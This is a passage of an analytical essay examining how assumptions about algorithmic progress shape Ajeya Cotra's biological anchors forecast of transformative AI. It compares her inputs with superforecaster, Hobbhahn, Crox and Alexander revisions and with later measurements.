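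Smooth curves make the dates later. If algorithmic progress follows the curve from the earlier example, slowing as it nears the cap, developers can afford the medium-horizon run in about 2047 instead of 2044. If hardware prices level off along the same kind of curve, the date is 2048 with algorithmic progress and 2077 without it. Algorithmic progress then moves the date forward by 29 years instead of 22, because the hardware slowdown matters most late in the century.

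### Why the rate and the cap have to change together

The cap sets the earliest possible date. With a cap of 3 OOM, nobody can train a medium-horizon model until the largest affordable run reaches 3e31 FLOP, however quickly algorithms improve. The rate of improvement matters only if it is too slow to reach the cap by then. Ten halvings, or 3 OOM, fit between 2020 and 2044 if each takes less than about 2.4 years. Cotra's halving time of two years is short enough, so any shorter one gives the same date.

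The table shows the date for the medium-horizon anchor under different combinations.

| Halving time | 3 OOM cap (Cotra) | 4 OOM cap | 5 OOM cap | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2046 | 2046 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 2 years | 2044 | 2042 | 2042 | 2042 |
| 16 months | 2044 | 2039 | 2039 | 2039 |
| 8 months | 2044 | 2039 | 2036 | 2033 |

Raising the cap while keeping Cotra's rate moves the forecast date at most two years earlier, because her rate allows only 3.3 orders of magnitude of progress by 2042. Shortening the halving time while keeping her cap doesn't change the date. Doing both moves it up to 11 years earlier. Someone who enters a faster measured rate in the spreadsheet and sees no change could easily conclude that the rate of progress is unimportant, but it has no effect there only because of the cap.

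The forecast date stays at 2033 under any cap on algorithmic progress above 5.8 OOM, because the requirement has fallen by only that much by then. A cap of 5.2 OOM, the median limit in Epoch AI's staff poll, would give 2035. The uncapped column becomes absurd only later. By 2070 it implies that training a transformative model takes under 1e12 FLOP, which an ordinary laptop can perform within seconds.

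An eight-month halving time is also an assumption. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the published figures of six to eight months agree only by accident, because the two for training are misleading and the third mostly reflects distillation into smaller models. If so, nobody has measured the rate of progress assumed in the bottom row of the table.

One OOM of algorithmic progress saves the time developers would otherwise need to afford ten times as much compute. That is 3.7 years while spending is growing quickly, 7.5 years between 2042 and 2078, and nearly 80 years once hardware has reached its limit. The first 3 OOM for the medium-horizon anchor save 7.5 years each because they replace compute that developers could buy only after 2042. A fourth would save about 4.5 years, and a fifth less than 4.

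### How much each anchor depends on it

The same calculation for the other anchors gives very different results.

| Anchor | No progress | Cotra's rate and cap | 8-month halving, Cotra's cap | 8-month halving, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2030 | 2028 | by 2025 | by 2025 |
| Short-horizon | 2041 | 2035 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2059 | 2042 | 2039 | 2031 |
| Medium-horizon | 2066 | 2044 | 2044 | 2033 |
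| Long-horizon | after 2100 | 2063 | 2063 | 2038 |
| Evolution | after 2100 | 2078 | 2078 | 2042 |

Algorithmic progress hardly changes the forecast date for the lifetime anchor. The anchor's median is only about 25 times the compute of the largest training run of 2025, and rapid growth in spending closes that gap within a few years. If compute requirements start to decline in 2025, the date is 2029, one year earlier than with no algorithmic progress.

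Apart from the lifetime anchor, only the short-horizon and genome anchors have rates in Cotra's forecast that are too slow to reach their caps in time. A faster rate therefore brings their forecast dates slightly closer even if the caps stay the same, by one year for the short-horizon anchor and three years for the genome anchor.

In the model, only better algorithms can make the median requirements of the long-horizon and evolution anchors affordable this century. The largest affordable run in 2100 is about 2e36 FLOP, some 45 times too small for the long-horizon median of 1e38 and tens of thousands of times too small for the evolution median of 1e41.

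The model allows evolution-sized training this century only if software and hardware both come very close to their assumed limits. After the full 5 OOM of algorithmic progress, the requirement is 1e36 FLOP, which developers reach only months before hardware prices stop falling. If progress were capped at 4 OOM, the requirement would be 1e37 FLOP, which they could not afford by 2100. They would also fall short if hardware progress followed a smooth curve, because the largest run in 2100 would then be less than half of 1e36 FLOP.

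### The median over all six anchors

How much algorithmic progress moves the whole forecast depends on which anchors matter at a given date. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together carry 35% of the weight, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%. The median therefore falls within the medium-horizon anchor's share, where algorithmic progress brings the date forward by more than 20 years. If the lifetime and short-horizon anchors had carried most of the weight, the forecast's assumptions about algorithms would have barely mattered.

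A rough version of the full model shows the effect. Treat each anchor as a bell curve on the log scale, centred on its median, with a standard deviation of 3 OOM. The probability that a developer can afford a transformative run by year t is

P(t) = sum over anchors of weight × Φ((log C(t) − log R(t)) / 3)

where R(t) is the anchor's requirement that year and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. The last 10% of the weight never counts, because Cotra places it beyond all six anchors.

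With her inputs, this approximation gives a probability of about 10% by 2030, 50% by 2048 and 80% by 2100. Epoch AI's summary of the real model gives 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The approximation's dates are a few years too early, partly because it leaves out the smooth curves, but it is close enough to compare assumptions.

| Algorithmic progress | Median date |
|---|---|
| None | 2070 |
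| Cotra's rates and caps | 2048 |
| Cotra's rates, caps doubled | 2045 |
| 8-month halving, Cotra's caps | 2047 |
| 8-month halving, caps doubled | 2035 |
| 8-month halving, no caps | 2034 |

Algorithmic progress moves the median by 22 years, and by 22 or 23 years if the standard deviation is 2 or 4 OOM instead of 3. The rate and the cap interact here as they did for the single anchor. Doubling the caps moves the median three years earlier and shortening the halving time moves it one year earlier, but making both changes moves it 13 years earlier.

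The early part of the forecast is much less sensitive to algorithmic progress, because most of the early probability comes from the anchors that need the least compute. Without algorithmic progress, the probability reaches 10% in about 2034 instead of 2030. By 2100, the probability is about 60% without progress and 80% with it, and most of the difference comes from the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors.

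This also explains why the median can be hard to interpret. Removing algorithmic progress moves it to about 2070. By then, spending has long stopped growing quickly and hardware is within a decade of its limit, so small changes in any input have large effects. For example, raising the 2020 requirement by one order of magnitude would delay the no-progress median by about seven and a half years.

### What published runs of the model found

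Cotra published conservative and aggressive settings, but they change several inputs together. The closest thing to a separate test of algorithmic progress is *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar. It draws on the institute's 2022 tournament, which asked 169 people to forecast risks to humanity. About half were superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Just over 30 of the superforecasters answered the questions that correspond to Cotra's inputs.

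The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms. One question asked how far training efficiency on ImageNet would improve over AlexNet by 2024 and 2030, and their median answers imply that the compute needed for training halves every 1.6 years. They were much more pessimistic about spending and hardware. They expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024, whereas Cotra assumed $1 billion for 2025. They expected spending to double only every 8.4 years and the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years.

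With their numbers, the model's median is about 2090, and the probability of transformative AI by 2050 is 20%. Slower growth in spending was the largest reason for the later date, followed by the slower fall in hardware prices, and the faster algorithms did not come close to offsetting the two.

The institute then checked whether the superforecasters' halving time of 1.6 years was too short, since Cotra had lengthened her measured halving times and the tournament question covered only image classifiers. It guessed that she had raised hers from about 14 months to 24, a factor of 1.7, and applied the same factor to the superforecasters' figure. This raised their halving time to 2.72 years but did not change the results significantly.

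The caps on algorithmic progress probably explain this. The tournament had no question about them, so the natural choice was to keep Cotra's. Progress reaches a 3 OOM cap in 16 years at 1.6 years per halving, and in 27 years at 2.72. Even the evolution anchor's 5 OOM cap takes only 45 years to reach at the slower rate. By 2090 all six requirements have been at their minimum for some time, so the median is the same at either rate.

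The approximation above supports this reading. With the superforecasters' inputs and Cotra's caps, it gives a median of 2085 and an 18% probability by 2050, close to the published results. Without any algorithmic progress, the median moves to about 2122. The institute's finding therefore shows that the model is insensitive to the halving time within a certain range, but it is weak evidence of how much algorithmic progress matters in total.

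Algorithmic progress saves more years under the superforecasters' pessimistic assumptions about compute. With their inputs, the largest affordable training run grows by only 0.11 OOM a year until hardware reaches its limit around 2109, so each OOM of algorithmic progress before then brings the forecast date forward by about nine years.

By contrast, a projection by Epoch AI leaves out algorithmic progress. It extrapolates the compute used to train notable models, which had been doubling about every six months since the start of deep learning, and assumes that growth eventually returns to its older pace of doubling roughly every 20 months. Under these assumptions, the largest training run exceeds the lowest anchor's requirement around August 2030, the median requirement of about 2e34 FLOP around August 2046, and the highest around May 2072. The 95% interval for the median requirement runs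 from 2039 to 2060.

These dates are at least 20 years earlier than the dates Cotra's inputs give for the larger anchors without algorithmic progress. The difference comes entirely from compute. Epoch AI's central path reaches about 2e35 FLOP in 2050, nearly a thousand times the largest run in Cotra's model that year. At her 2050 prices, such a run would cost around $440 trillion, almost nine times US GDP. Epoch AI calls these projections rather than predictions, and doubts that they are particularly good ones.

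The projection is still useful as a test of the general rule. Adding Cotra's two-year halving time and 3 OOM cap moves the date for the median requirement from 2046 to about 2038. The shift is about eight years, compared with more than 20 in her model, because compute grows much faster in this projection.

Algorithms also account for less of the model than one might infer from the dates. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* adds up the gains in Cotra's report for the evolution anchor over 30 years, starting from the largest projects of 2020. Of about 13 OOM in total, about 6 come from spending, 3.5 from cheaper compute and 3.5 from better algorithms. Algorithms therefore contribute only about a quarter, even though this anchor has the fastest rate of algorithmic progress and the highest cap on it.

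The 3.5 OOM is lower than the 4.5 OOM that the hard-stop formula gives for fifteen halvings in 30 years. The 5 OOM cap doesn't explain the gap, since 4.5 is below it. The smooth curve used earlier gives 3.6 OOM, which suggests that Cotra's spreadsheet uses a similar one. Adding 13 OOM to a run of about 1e23 FLOP would give developers in 2050 the equivalent of 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, 5 OOM short of the compute needed to repeat evolution.

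## What separates the conservative and aggressive forecasts?

Besides her best guess, Cotra published a conservative forecast, with a median of about 2080, and an aggressive one, with a median of about 2040. Algorithmic progress probably accounts for about a third of the 40 years between them. The rest comes from her changes to the anchor weights, hardware prices and spending. In the conservative forecast, for example, the largest training run of 2025 costs $300 million instead of $1 billion.

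### Changing one input at a time

Slower algorithmic progress alone could hardly produce the conservative date of 2080, because progress would have to almost stop for sixty years. In the approximation from the previous section, removing all algorithmic progress moves the best-guess median from 2048 to 2070, or to the mid-2080s if hardware prices level off smoothly instead of stopping at a limit.

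The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at Cotra's best guess. The pessimistic and optimistic values are round numbers meant to show how sensitive the date is to each input, not the settings of her conservative and aggressive forecasts.

| Input | Pessimistic value | Median | Optimistic value | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic halving times | 1.5 times as long | 2050 | 1.5 times as short | 2047 |
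| Algorithmic caps | 1 OOM lower | 2055 | 1 OOM higher | 2045 |
| Halving times and caps together | both | 2055 | both | 2042 |
| Halving time of hardware prices | 3.5 years | 2055 | 2 years | 2044 |
| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | $300 million | 2048 | $3 billion | 2048 |
| Anchor weights | 10 points from short to long horizon | 2052 | 10 points from long to short horizon | 2043 |

The two algorithmic inputs together account for 13 years, most of which comes from the caps. The median is about 2072 if every input in the table takes its pessimistic value and about 2037 if every input takes its optimistic value. This 35-year gap is close to Cotra's gap of 40 years, so moderate changes in several inputs are enough to explain Cotra's gap.

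The answer does not change when the limits on both hardware and algorithms are smooth curves. The best-guess median is then 2052, the same as Cotra's, and varying the algorithmic inputs moves it between 2046 and 2060.

The starting level of spending does not affect the median. Spending that starts at $300 million reaches 1% of GDP in 2046 instead of 2042, still before the median year. This delays only the early part of the forecast, where the probability reaches 10% a little over a year later.

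The two versions differ more at the far end of the distribution. Karnofsky wrote that developers will probably be able to afford even the most demanding anchors this century. Matthew Barnett replied in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* that this depends mainly on how fast hardware prices fall, and that under Cotra's conservative assumptions developers do not come close to repeating evolution by 2100.

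### One fixed value per input

Barnett's main objection is that Cotra enters a single number each for algorithmic progress, hardware prices and spending, and this applies to all three versions of the forecast. A user who is unsure whether compute requirements halve every 16 months or every three years has to choose one value, and the forecast looks equally certain either way. Rerunning the model with conservative settings shows how far the date moves, but it does not combine the possibilities into one distribution.

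Uncertainty about the halving time also makes the total gain more uncertain the further ahead the forecast looks. If the halving time could be anywhere between 16 months and three years, and no cap applies, the total gain is between 1 and 2.3 OOM by 2030 and between 2 and 4.5 OOM by 2040. A fixed amount of spread added to the 2020 distribution cannot represent this, because it would be too large for the early years or too small for the later ones.

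A forecaster can account for uncertainty about algorithmic progress by running the model at several rates and averaging the probabilities. For example, they could give equal chances to no algorithmic progress, Cotra's own rates and caps, and an eight-month halving time without caps.

| Assumption about algorithms | Probability by 2030 | Median | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates and caps only | 10% | 2048 | 80% |
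| Equal chances of all three | 16% | 2043 | 77% |

Uncertainty about algorithmic progress raises the probability of TAI by 2030 by more than half and slightly lowers the late probability. The 2030 probability rises because fast progress would increase it more than slow progress would reduce it. Removing all progress lowers it from 10% to about 6%, whereas the fast case raises it to about 30%. A reader commenting on Barnett's post also argued that added uncertainty should raise people's estimates of the chance of TAI by 2030.

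Barnett still expected his corrections to make the forecast later, because he also thought hardware would improve more slowly. He expected prices to keep halving every three to four years, as they had over the previous decade, or to fall even more slowly. He gave only a 20% chance that the trend would speed up over the next 20 years and stay fast for another 30. In the approximation, a halving time of three to four years puts the median between 2051 and 2059.

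He gave no new figure for algorithmic progress, but suggested similar caution about anything that depends on hardware progress, which might include algorithms. If prices halve every 3.5 years, lengthening the algorithmic halving times in the same proportion moves the median only from 2055 to 2056, because most anchors still reach their caps by then.

Barnett concluded that the report should not narrow anyone's uncertainty by much. Before 2020 he had thought advanced AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and he still thought so after reading it. He acknowledged that Cotra made modest claims for the model and had tested its sensitivity herself. He mostly objected to readers who treated the final curve as if it captured all the uncertainty.

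### Hobbhahn's revision

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn made the same objection in 2022 and asked for distributions that change over time. Unlike Barnett, he thought most of the corrections moved the TAI forecast earlier. The table gives his main changes. The aggressive column is his own version, not Cotra's.

| Input or result | Cotra's best guess | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive version |
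|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic halving time | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years |
| Halving time of hardware prices | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Computing speed of the model compared with the brain | 10 times | about a third | a tenth |
| 10% probability | 2032 | 2025 | before 2025 |
| 50% probability | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |
| 75% probability | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 |

Hobbhahn gave three reasons for assuming faster algorithmic progress. Transformers seemed to be improving faster than the image classifiers on which Cotra based her figure. AI was starting to help with research, for instance by finding faster ways to multiply matrices. And the usual measurements left out what he called "software for hardware", such as compilers and programming libraries that get more out of each chip.

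The last of these may already be partly counted in Cotra's price of compute, which depends on how much of a chip's theoretical speed developers use. She assumed about a third in 2020, and in 2022 thought it had risen to perhaps half. Better libraries can therefore show up as cheaper compute, and a user who also shortens the algorithmic halving time to account for them would count the same gain twice.

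Faster algorithmic progress explains little of why Hobbhahn's forecast is earlier than Cotra's. His table lists no new caps, and with Cotra's caps his best-guess inputs give a median of 2035 in the approximation, a year earlier than he reports. Restoring Cotra's halving times delays this median by about two years, while restoring only her assumption about computing speed delays it by about ten.

Lowering the assumed computing speed from ten times the brain's to a third of the brain's cuts FLOP per subjective second by 1.5 OOM, but it cuts training compute by about 2.7 OOM because speed enters the neural network formula twice. Hobbhahn justified the lower speed by arguing that people learn inefficiently, since they see little data and can't learn in parallel, and so may need larger brains than a network with better training would. This claim is more about brains than about algorithms, and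 the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for faster algorithmic progress.

Hobbhahn also tried to correct for the fixed values by hand. His personal forecast in 2022 had a median of 2041, with a 10% probability by 2028 and 75% by 2058, a somewhat wider spread than his version of the model gave. He said he found the arguments for both very short and much longer timelines convincing and had no good way to settle the conflict.

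By December 2023 he thought that even his aggressive forecast was too slow, and put his median at 2030 or earlier. He also withdrew the only one of his corrections that had delayed the forecast, a slower fall in hardware prices. He had calculated that rate for 32-bit arithmetic, but developers train networks in lower precision, where chips have improved faster.

### What the tournament's forecasters expected

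The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides a check from forecasters who had no stake in Cotra's model. For its question about ImageNet efficiency, one team extrapolated the 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown had found by 2019. At the same pace, the gain would reach about 380-fold by the end of 2024 and 9,800-fold by the end of 2030, a further 26-fold increase in six years.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* converts the forecasts into halving times by comparing the answers for 2024 and 2030. The superforecasters' median halving time of 1.6 years implies a 13-fold gain over that period, compared with 8-fold at Cotra's fastest rate and about 3-fold at her slowest. The paper also uses the forecasters' 5th and 95th percentiles to build its own conservative and aggressive versions of the forecast.

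| Input or result | Cotra | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic halving time | 2–3.5 years | 3.4 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years |
| Halving time of hardware prices | 2.5 years | 7.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 years |
| Cost of the largest run (2024; Cotra 2025) | $1 billion | $10 million | $35 million | $70 million |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 11.2 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 years |
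| Probability of affording TAI by 2050 | 46% | 7% | 20% | 32% |
| Median date | 2050 | after 2100 | 2090 | 2065 |

In the comparison, Cotra's spending has a doubling time of 2.5 years, slightly longer than the two years she uses up to 2040.

The forecasters' aggressive figure for algorithms is almost the same as their median, possibly because of the method. Someone who expects fast progress gives high numbers for both 2024 and 2030, so the ratio between them hardly changes. The range of 1.5 to 3.4 years is therefore a weaker measure of the forecasters' uncertainty than it seems.

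The algorithmic figures also explain little of the difference between the tournament's own versions. Even at 3.4 years per halving, the medium-horizon requirement falls by its maximum of 3 OOM in about 34 years. That is in the 2050s, before the earliest of the three medians.

Forecasters who expected faster progress mostly extended the existing trend. Some thought the field was young and had plenty left to discover. Others argued that developers would care more about efficiency once they ran short of compute. One team pointed to newer networks that classified images well with far fewer operations per image than EfficientNet, the record-holder in 2019. This is suggestive, but training compute also depends on how many epochs a network needs. A few mentioned quantum computing, which would be an improvement in hardware.

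On the other side, some doubted that a 44-fold gain every seven years would continue, and others suspected that a good image classifier needs some minimum amount of computation. Researchers seemed to be focusing on very large models and accuracy. One team noted that OpenAI's public page for new efficiency records had received no submissions, and took this as a sign that people had lost interest in efficiency.

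The lack of submissions may reflect the way the question is set up more than the pace of algorithmic progress. If nobody retrains new networks to AlexNet's level, the official record stays at 44 no matter how much training methods improve. At least one of the lowest forecasts came from someone who allowed for long periods without an update to the table.

In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% probability that TAI, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, would arrive by 2070. Cotra's model gives about 35% with the superforecasters' inputs, so they evidently disagreed with something more basic than the inputs, perhaps the 2020 compute requirements or the idea that enough compute leads to such growth. The tournament's experts, few of whom worked on AI, gave a wider range, and their most aggressive inputs produced a 51% probability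 by 2050, the only result above Cotra's.

### The forecasts against the measurements

The next table compares the forecast halving times with the main later measurements. It shows 95% intervals for the measurements and the conservative-to-aggressive range for the tournament.

| Source | Halving time in months | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 24–42, depending on the anchor | none |
| Tournament superforecasters | 19 | 18–41 |
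| Hobbhahn's best guess | 16–19 | none |
| Hobbhahn's aggressive version | 12–16 | none |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, image classifiers | 9 | 4–25 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, language models | 8.4 | 4.5–14.3 |

Every forecast is slower than both central measurements, and only Hobbhahn's aggressive version overlaps with the interval for language models. The tournament's forecasters and Cotra started from the same evidence, the 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown measured, so their rough agreement does not independently support a slow rate.

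The comparison counts more against the tournament forecasts than against Cotra's, because Cotra deliberately lengthened the measured halving time. The tournament forecasters were asked about ImageNet itself, yet even their aggressive halving time was twice as long as the estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu published in December 2022, about six weeks after the tournament closed. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the tournament question fixed accuracy at AlexNet's level and the estimate covers all levels.

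One measurement does fall within the tournament's range, the 22-month halving time from the two later changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified.

The tournament's other inputs were also too pessimistic. By 2023, estimates of the cost of the largest training run had passed the superforecasters' median for 2024, and the price of compute was below their 90% range. On one team, five of the eight people who forecast hardware prices had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article and predicted future prices higher than the current ones. The 2090 median is therefore a poor guide to when TAI might become affordable, since it depends mainly on those two inputs.

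## Did this assumption make the forecast too late?

The low rate of algorithmic progress Cotra assumed probably made her forecast too late, but correcting the rate alone does not fix it. In her model, the caps delay the date more than the rate does. The best-known recalculation, which gives a date near 2030, also assumes a much lower compute requirement than the original. Nobody has built TAI yet, so how late the forecast was is still a matter of judgement.

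### Alexander's diagnosis

In his February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander blamed the algorithmic assumption for making Cotra's forecast too late. He gives her credit for most of the rest. AI has improved mainly because companies trained with more compute, better algorithms have behaved much like extra compute, and spending and hardware prices changed at roughly the rates she expected. But most forecasters now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people, between the late 2020s and the 2040s, so he considers a date in the 2050s about twenty years too late.

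According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson both had algorithms improving by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI's figure is 200%, or threefold. His figure for Cotra is fair, since the weighted average across her anchors is about 35%. Epoch AI also has physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, which combines with the algorithmic gains to make effective compute grow 10.7-fold. Alexander compares this with 3.6-fold for the older forecasts, but that figure is probably a slip. Cotra's inputs give only 2.3- to 2.6-fold a year after 2025, so the true gap is wider than he describes.

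He attributes the low rate to Cotra's main source, which measured progress in matching AlexNet. By 2019 that was easy and left researchers little to gain, whereas frontier AI was a hard problem with plenty of room for improvement. However, Cotra also lowered the rate herself by lengthening the 16-month halving time she started from, which is a gain of 68% a year. On a log scale, her starting evidence accounts for nearly three-quarters of the gap between her rate and 200%, and her adjustment accounts for the rest.

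The blogger nostalgebraist noticed the weak point early. Nostalgebraist mainly complained that the forecast amounted to assuming that Moore's law would continue. In passing, nostalgebraist also pointed out that Cotra had based her algorithmic forecast on one paper about image classifiers (though she also drew on Christiano's reading of Grace's survey), and objected that she had spent her time on the wrong parts of the model. Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right in spirit, and says Cotra agrees.

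### What Crox changed

Alexander's numbers come from John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025 in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*. With its original settings, the model predicted that AI would be able to automate the whole economy by about 2040. Alexander writes that Epoch AI's numbers move this date to 2030. This simplifies Crox's post, which reports the effects of two changes separately.

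| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox's date of "around 2030" is an average over scenarios that run from 2026 to 2035.

The first change raises the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year. Davidson's model calculates the rate of algorithmic progress from research effort instead of taking it as an input, so Crox raised the yearly growth of research input from 18% to 140% and left the returns to research at 1.25. This gives about threefold algorithmic progress a year (2.4^1.25).

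The second change cuts the compute needed for full automation about 5,000-fold, from 1e36 FLOP to about 2e32, without changing the speed of progress. Crox judged that systems from late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and estimated that they used about 1e27 FLOP of effective compute, measured against 2022 algorithms. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes 6 OOM, so starting from 2.5% puts full automation at about 2e32 FLOP. Crox calls this the more debatable of his changes and admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data. In Cotra's model, the equivalent change would be to replace the anchors.

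Even the first change is only partly due to faster algorithms, which make up a little over half of the increase from 2.5-fold to 12-fold on a log scale. If the shift from 2040 to late 2034 divides in the same proportion, algorithms account for about three years of it. This estimate is rough because the inputs interact.

The other part comes from physical compute, on which Alexander thought the older forecasts did well. Cotra forecast that the compute used in the largest training run would grow about fourfold a year from 2019 to 2025, close to what Epoch AI measured, but only 1.9-fold a year afterwards. She and Epoch AI therefore differ mostly about whether the fast growth will continue. Alexander's comparison of growth rates also hides errors in the starting levels. Crox cites an estimate that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost $400 million to train, while Cotra assumed $1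 billion for that year.

In Crox's central scenario, algorithmic progress slows from 3-fold to 2.25-fold a year by the early 2030s, and compute growth slows from 4-fold to 2.5-fold. In his conservative scenario, algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year, barely faster than Cotra's fastest rate, and full automation still comes around 2035. That scenario relies on AI speeding up research near the end, an effect that Cotra's model leaves out. So a slow rate of algorithmic progress does not by itself produce a date in the 2050s.

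### The same corrections in Cotra's model

Alexander argues that correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. In Cotra's own model, that is true only if the caps are also removed. The table uses the approximation from earlier sections.

| Assumptions | Median |
|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 2048 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year, Cotra's caps | 2047 |
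| The same, and compute grows 3.6-fold a year from 2025 | 2047 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year, no caps | 2033 |
| The same, and compute grows 3.6-fold a year from 2025 | 2031 |

In the third and fifth rows, compute grows at the faster rate until spending reaches Cotra's limit, which happens around the end of 2030 instead of 2042. Both dates are well before 2047, so the extra growth doesn't change the median in the third row.

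The last row keeps Cotra's anchors and gives a date close to Crox's 2030. This supports Alexander's broader claim that her framework produces a date near current expectations once the inputs change. But he does not discuss the caps, the input that matters most.

### Is 200% the right figure?

The 200% comes from studies of language model pre-training, which leave a wide range around it. Epoch AI itself uses the figure loosely. Its *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* includes better data as well as better training techniques in the threefold yearly saving, and uses that saving to help explain how the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 with its R1 model, presumably at a fraction of the development cost. DeepSeek was catching up, whereas Cotra's model depends on progress at the frontier.

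Cotra's fastest rate, 1.4-fold a year, could still be right if only about a third of the measured progress carries over to TAI. In his comparison, Alexander counts progress on language models as progress towards TAI, and nobody can yet check whether it is.

Crox raises the same doubt. Some of the measured gains may come from tuning that helps one family of models but not the next, in which case the true rate is lower than threefold. But he also thinks the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models might push it to tenfold or more, and Epoch AI's 2026 guess for all training is tenfold. If the correct figure for TAI lies between 1.4-fold and 10-fold, Cotra's best guess was at the slow end. The evidence since 2020 suggests that her guess was too slow, but doesn't settle by how much.

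### Has the forecast failed?

Cotra's median year is still more than two decades away, so nobody can yet check the forecast against what happened. Alexander's "too late" means later than informed people now expect.

Some forecasters expect AGI very soon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that events had moved at 58 to 66% of the scenario's pace. At 65%, the same transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expects slower growth in compute and staff to delay it further, before counting any help from AI in research.

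Alexander gave a looser argument in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. He expects effective compute to grow another 1,000- to 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. He reasons that if progress is equally likely to run slower than the trend, on it, or faster, there is about a two-thirds chance of AGI within five to ten years. One reader replied that this ignores the chance that current methods stall or the industry's finances collapse, either of which could delay AGI by decades. Alexander thought a crash would delay it by only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would carry on. Another reader doubted that, arguing that nobody would build new chip factories after a crash and the supply of compute would stop accelerating.

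That last objection matters for Cotra's model, which relies heavily on the growth of compute. The late end of Alexander's range, the 2040s, is also less than a decade from her median. If AGI arrives then, the algorithmic assumption will have made the forecast a few years too late, and her caps may look sensible.

These dates are also for different events. Cotra asked when a developer could first afford to train a model that would transform the economy. Crox asked when AI could do every task people were paid for in 2020, and the AI Futures Project asked when AI would become superintelligent. If AI automated coding in 2028, that would not settle whether Cotra was wrong about TAI.

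The years since 2020 are a weak test of the compute requirement, too. Suppose algorithms have improved threefold a year and the largest run of 2025 used the 4e26 FLOP that Cotra assumed. That run would be equivalent to about 1e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is ten times the median of the lifetime anchor and a hundredth of the short-horizon median. In the approximation, the chance that this would have been enough for TAI is about 10%. The absence of TAI in 2025 is therefore slight evidence against the lifetime anchor and almost no evidence for or against the others.

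### What Cotra changed in 2022

In August 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040 and raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. These were her overall judgements, not a new run of the spreadsheet, and she gave no new halving time for algorithms. One reader, who had heard that newer data suggested efficiency doubled every year, asked whether she still assumed a doubling time of two and a half years.

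Her largest change was to lower the bar for TAI. She had pictured a model able to do almost any remote job, including most scientific research, but now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science. In her example, a field that needs ten more years to build an AI scientist would need only one if AI systems doing the research made progress ten times as fast.

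This changes the role of algorithmic progress in the argument, because faster algorithmic progress is now part of what the arrival of TAI means. Cotra acknowledged that she had forecast algorithms, hardware and spending with simple trend lines and had given them little thought. She wanted to model progress as depending on research investment, which she expected to rise once AI products made money, and on AI's own contribution to research.

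She also thought that training could work with shorter horizons than she had assumed, and that she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much compute a dollar bought in 2020. In the approximation, the second correction alone moves the median from 2048 to 2042. So most of Cotra's shift to 2040 comes from a correction to hardware prices, an input Alexander thinks she did well on.

### Did the conclusion come before the parameters?

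A commenter on Alexander's retrospective argued instead that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance. If Cotra had used a faster rate for algorithms, the commenter said, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. The commenter accused her only of the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not of dishonesty. As evidence, they noted that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, although she said it came largely from thinking and talking to people and less from events.

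Alexander replied that the more he looked into this, the less he believed it. He argued that Cotra had little freedom to choose the rate because so little evidence was available, and that most of her other inputs turned out about right. He added that even if she had adjusted the rate in the opposite direction, the forecast would still have been far too late.

The commenter replied that the 2022 update listed about five changes that shortened the forecast, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra could therefore have reached an earlier date in 2020 by several routes. This is a good point about the model, and it is stronger because she set the caps by judgement. With Hernandez and Brown's unadjusted halving time of 16 months and no caps, the approximation gives a median of 2040. With a halving time of about 11 months, the median would have been 2036. The evidence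 available in 2020 was compatible with dates more than a decade before the one she published.

Cotra's freedom to choose does not show that she chose for social reasons. In 2022 she described pressures on her in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier work look less reasonable, which was a reason to move slowly. But most of her social circle expected TAI soon, and over two years she had constantly heard that her forecast was too late and hardly ever that it was too early. The commenter conceded that the hypothesis is worryingly hard to test, and another reader said that guessing at forecasters' motives had misled him more often than looking at their track records.

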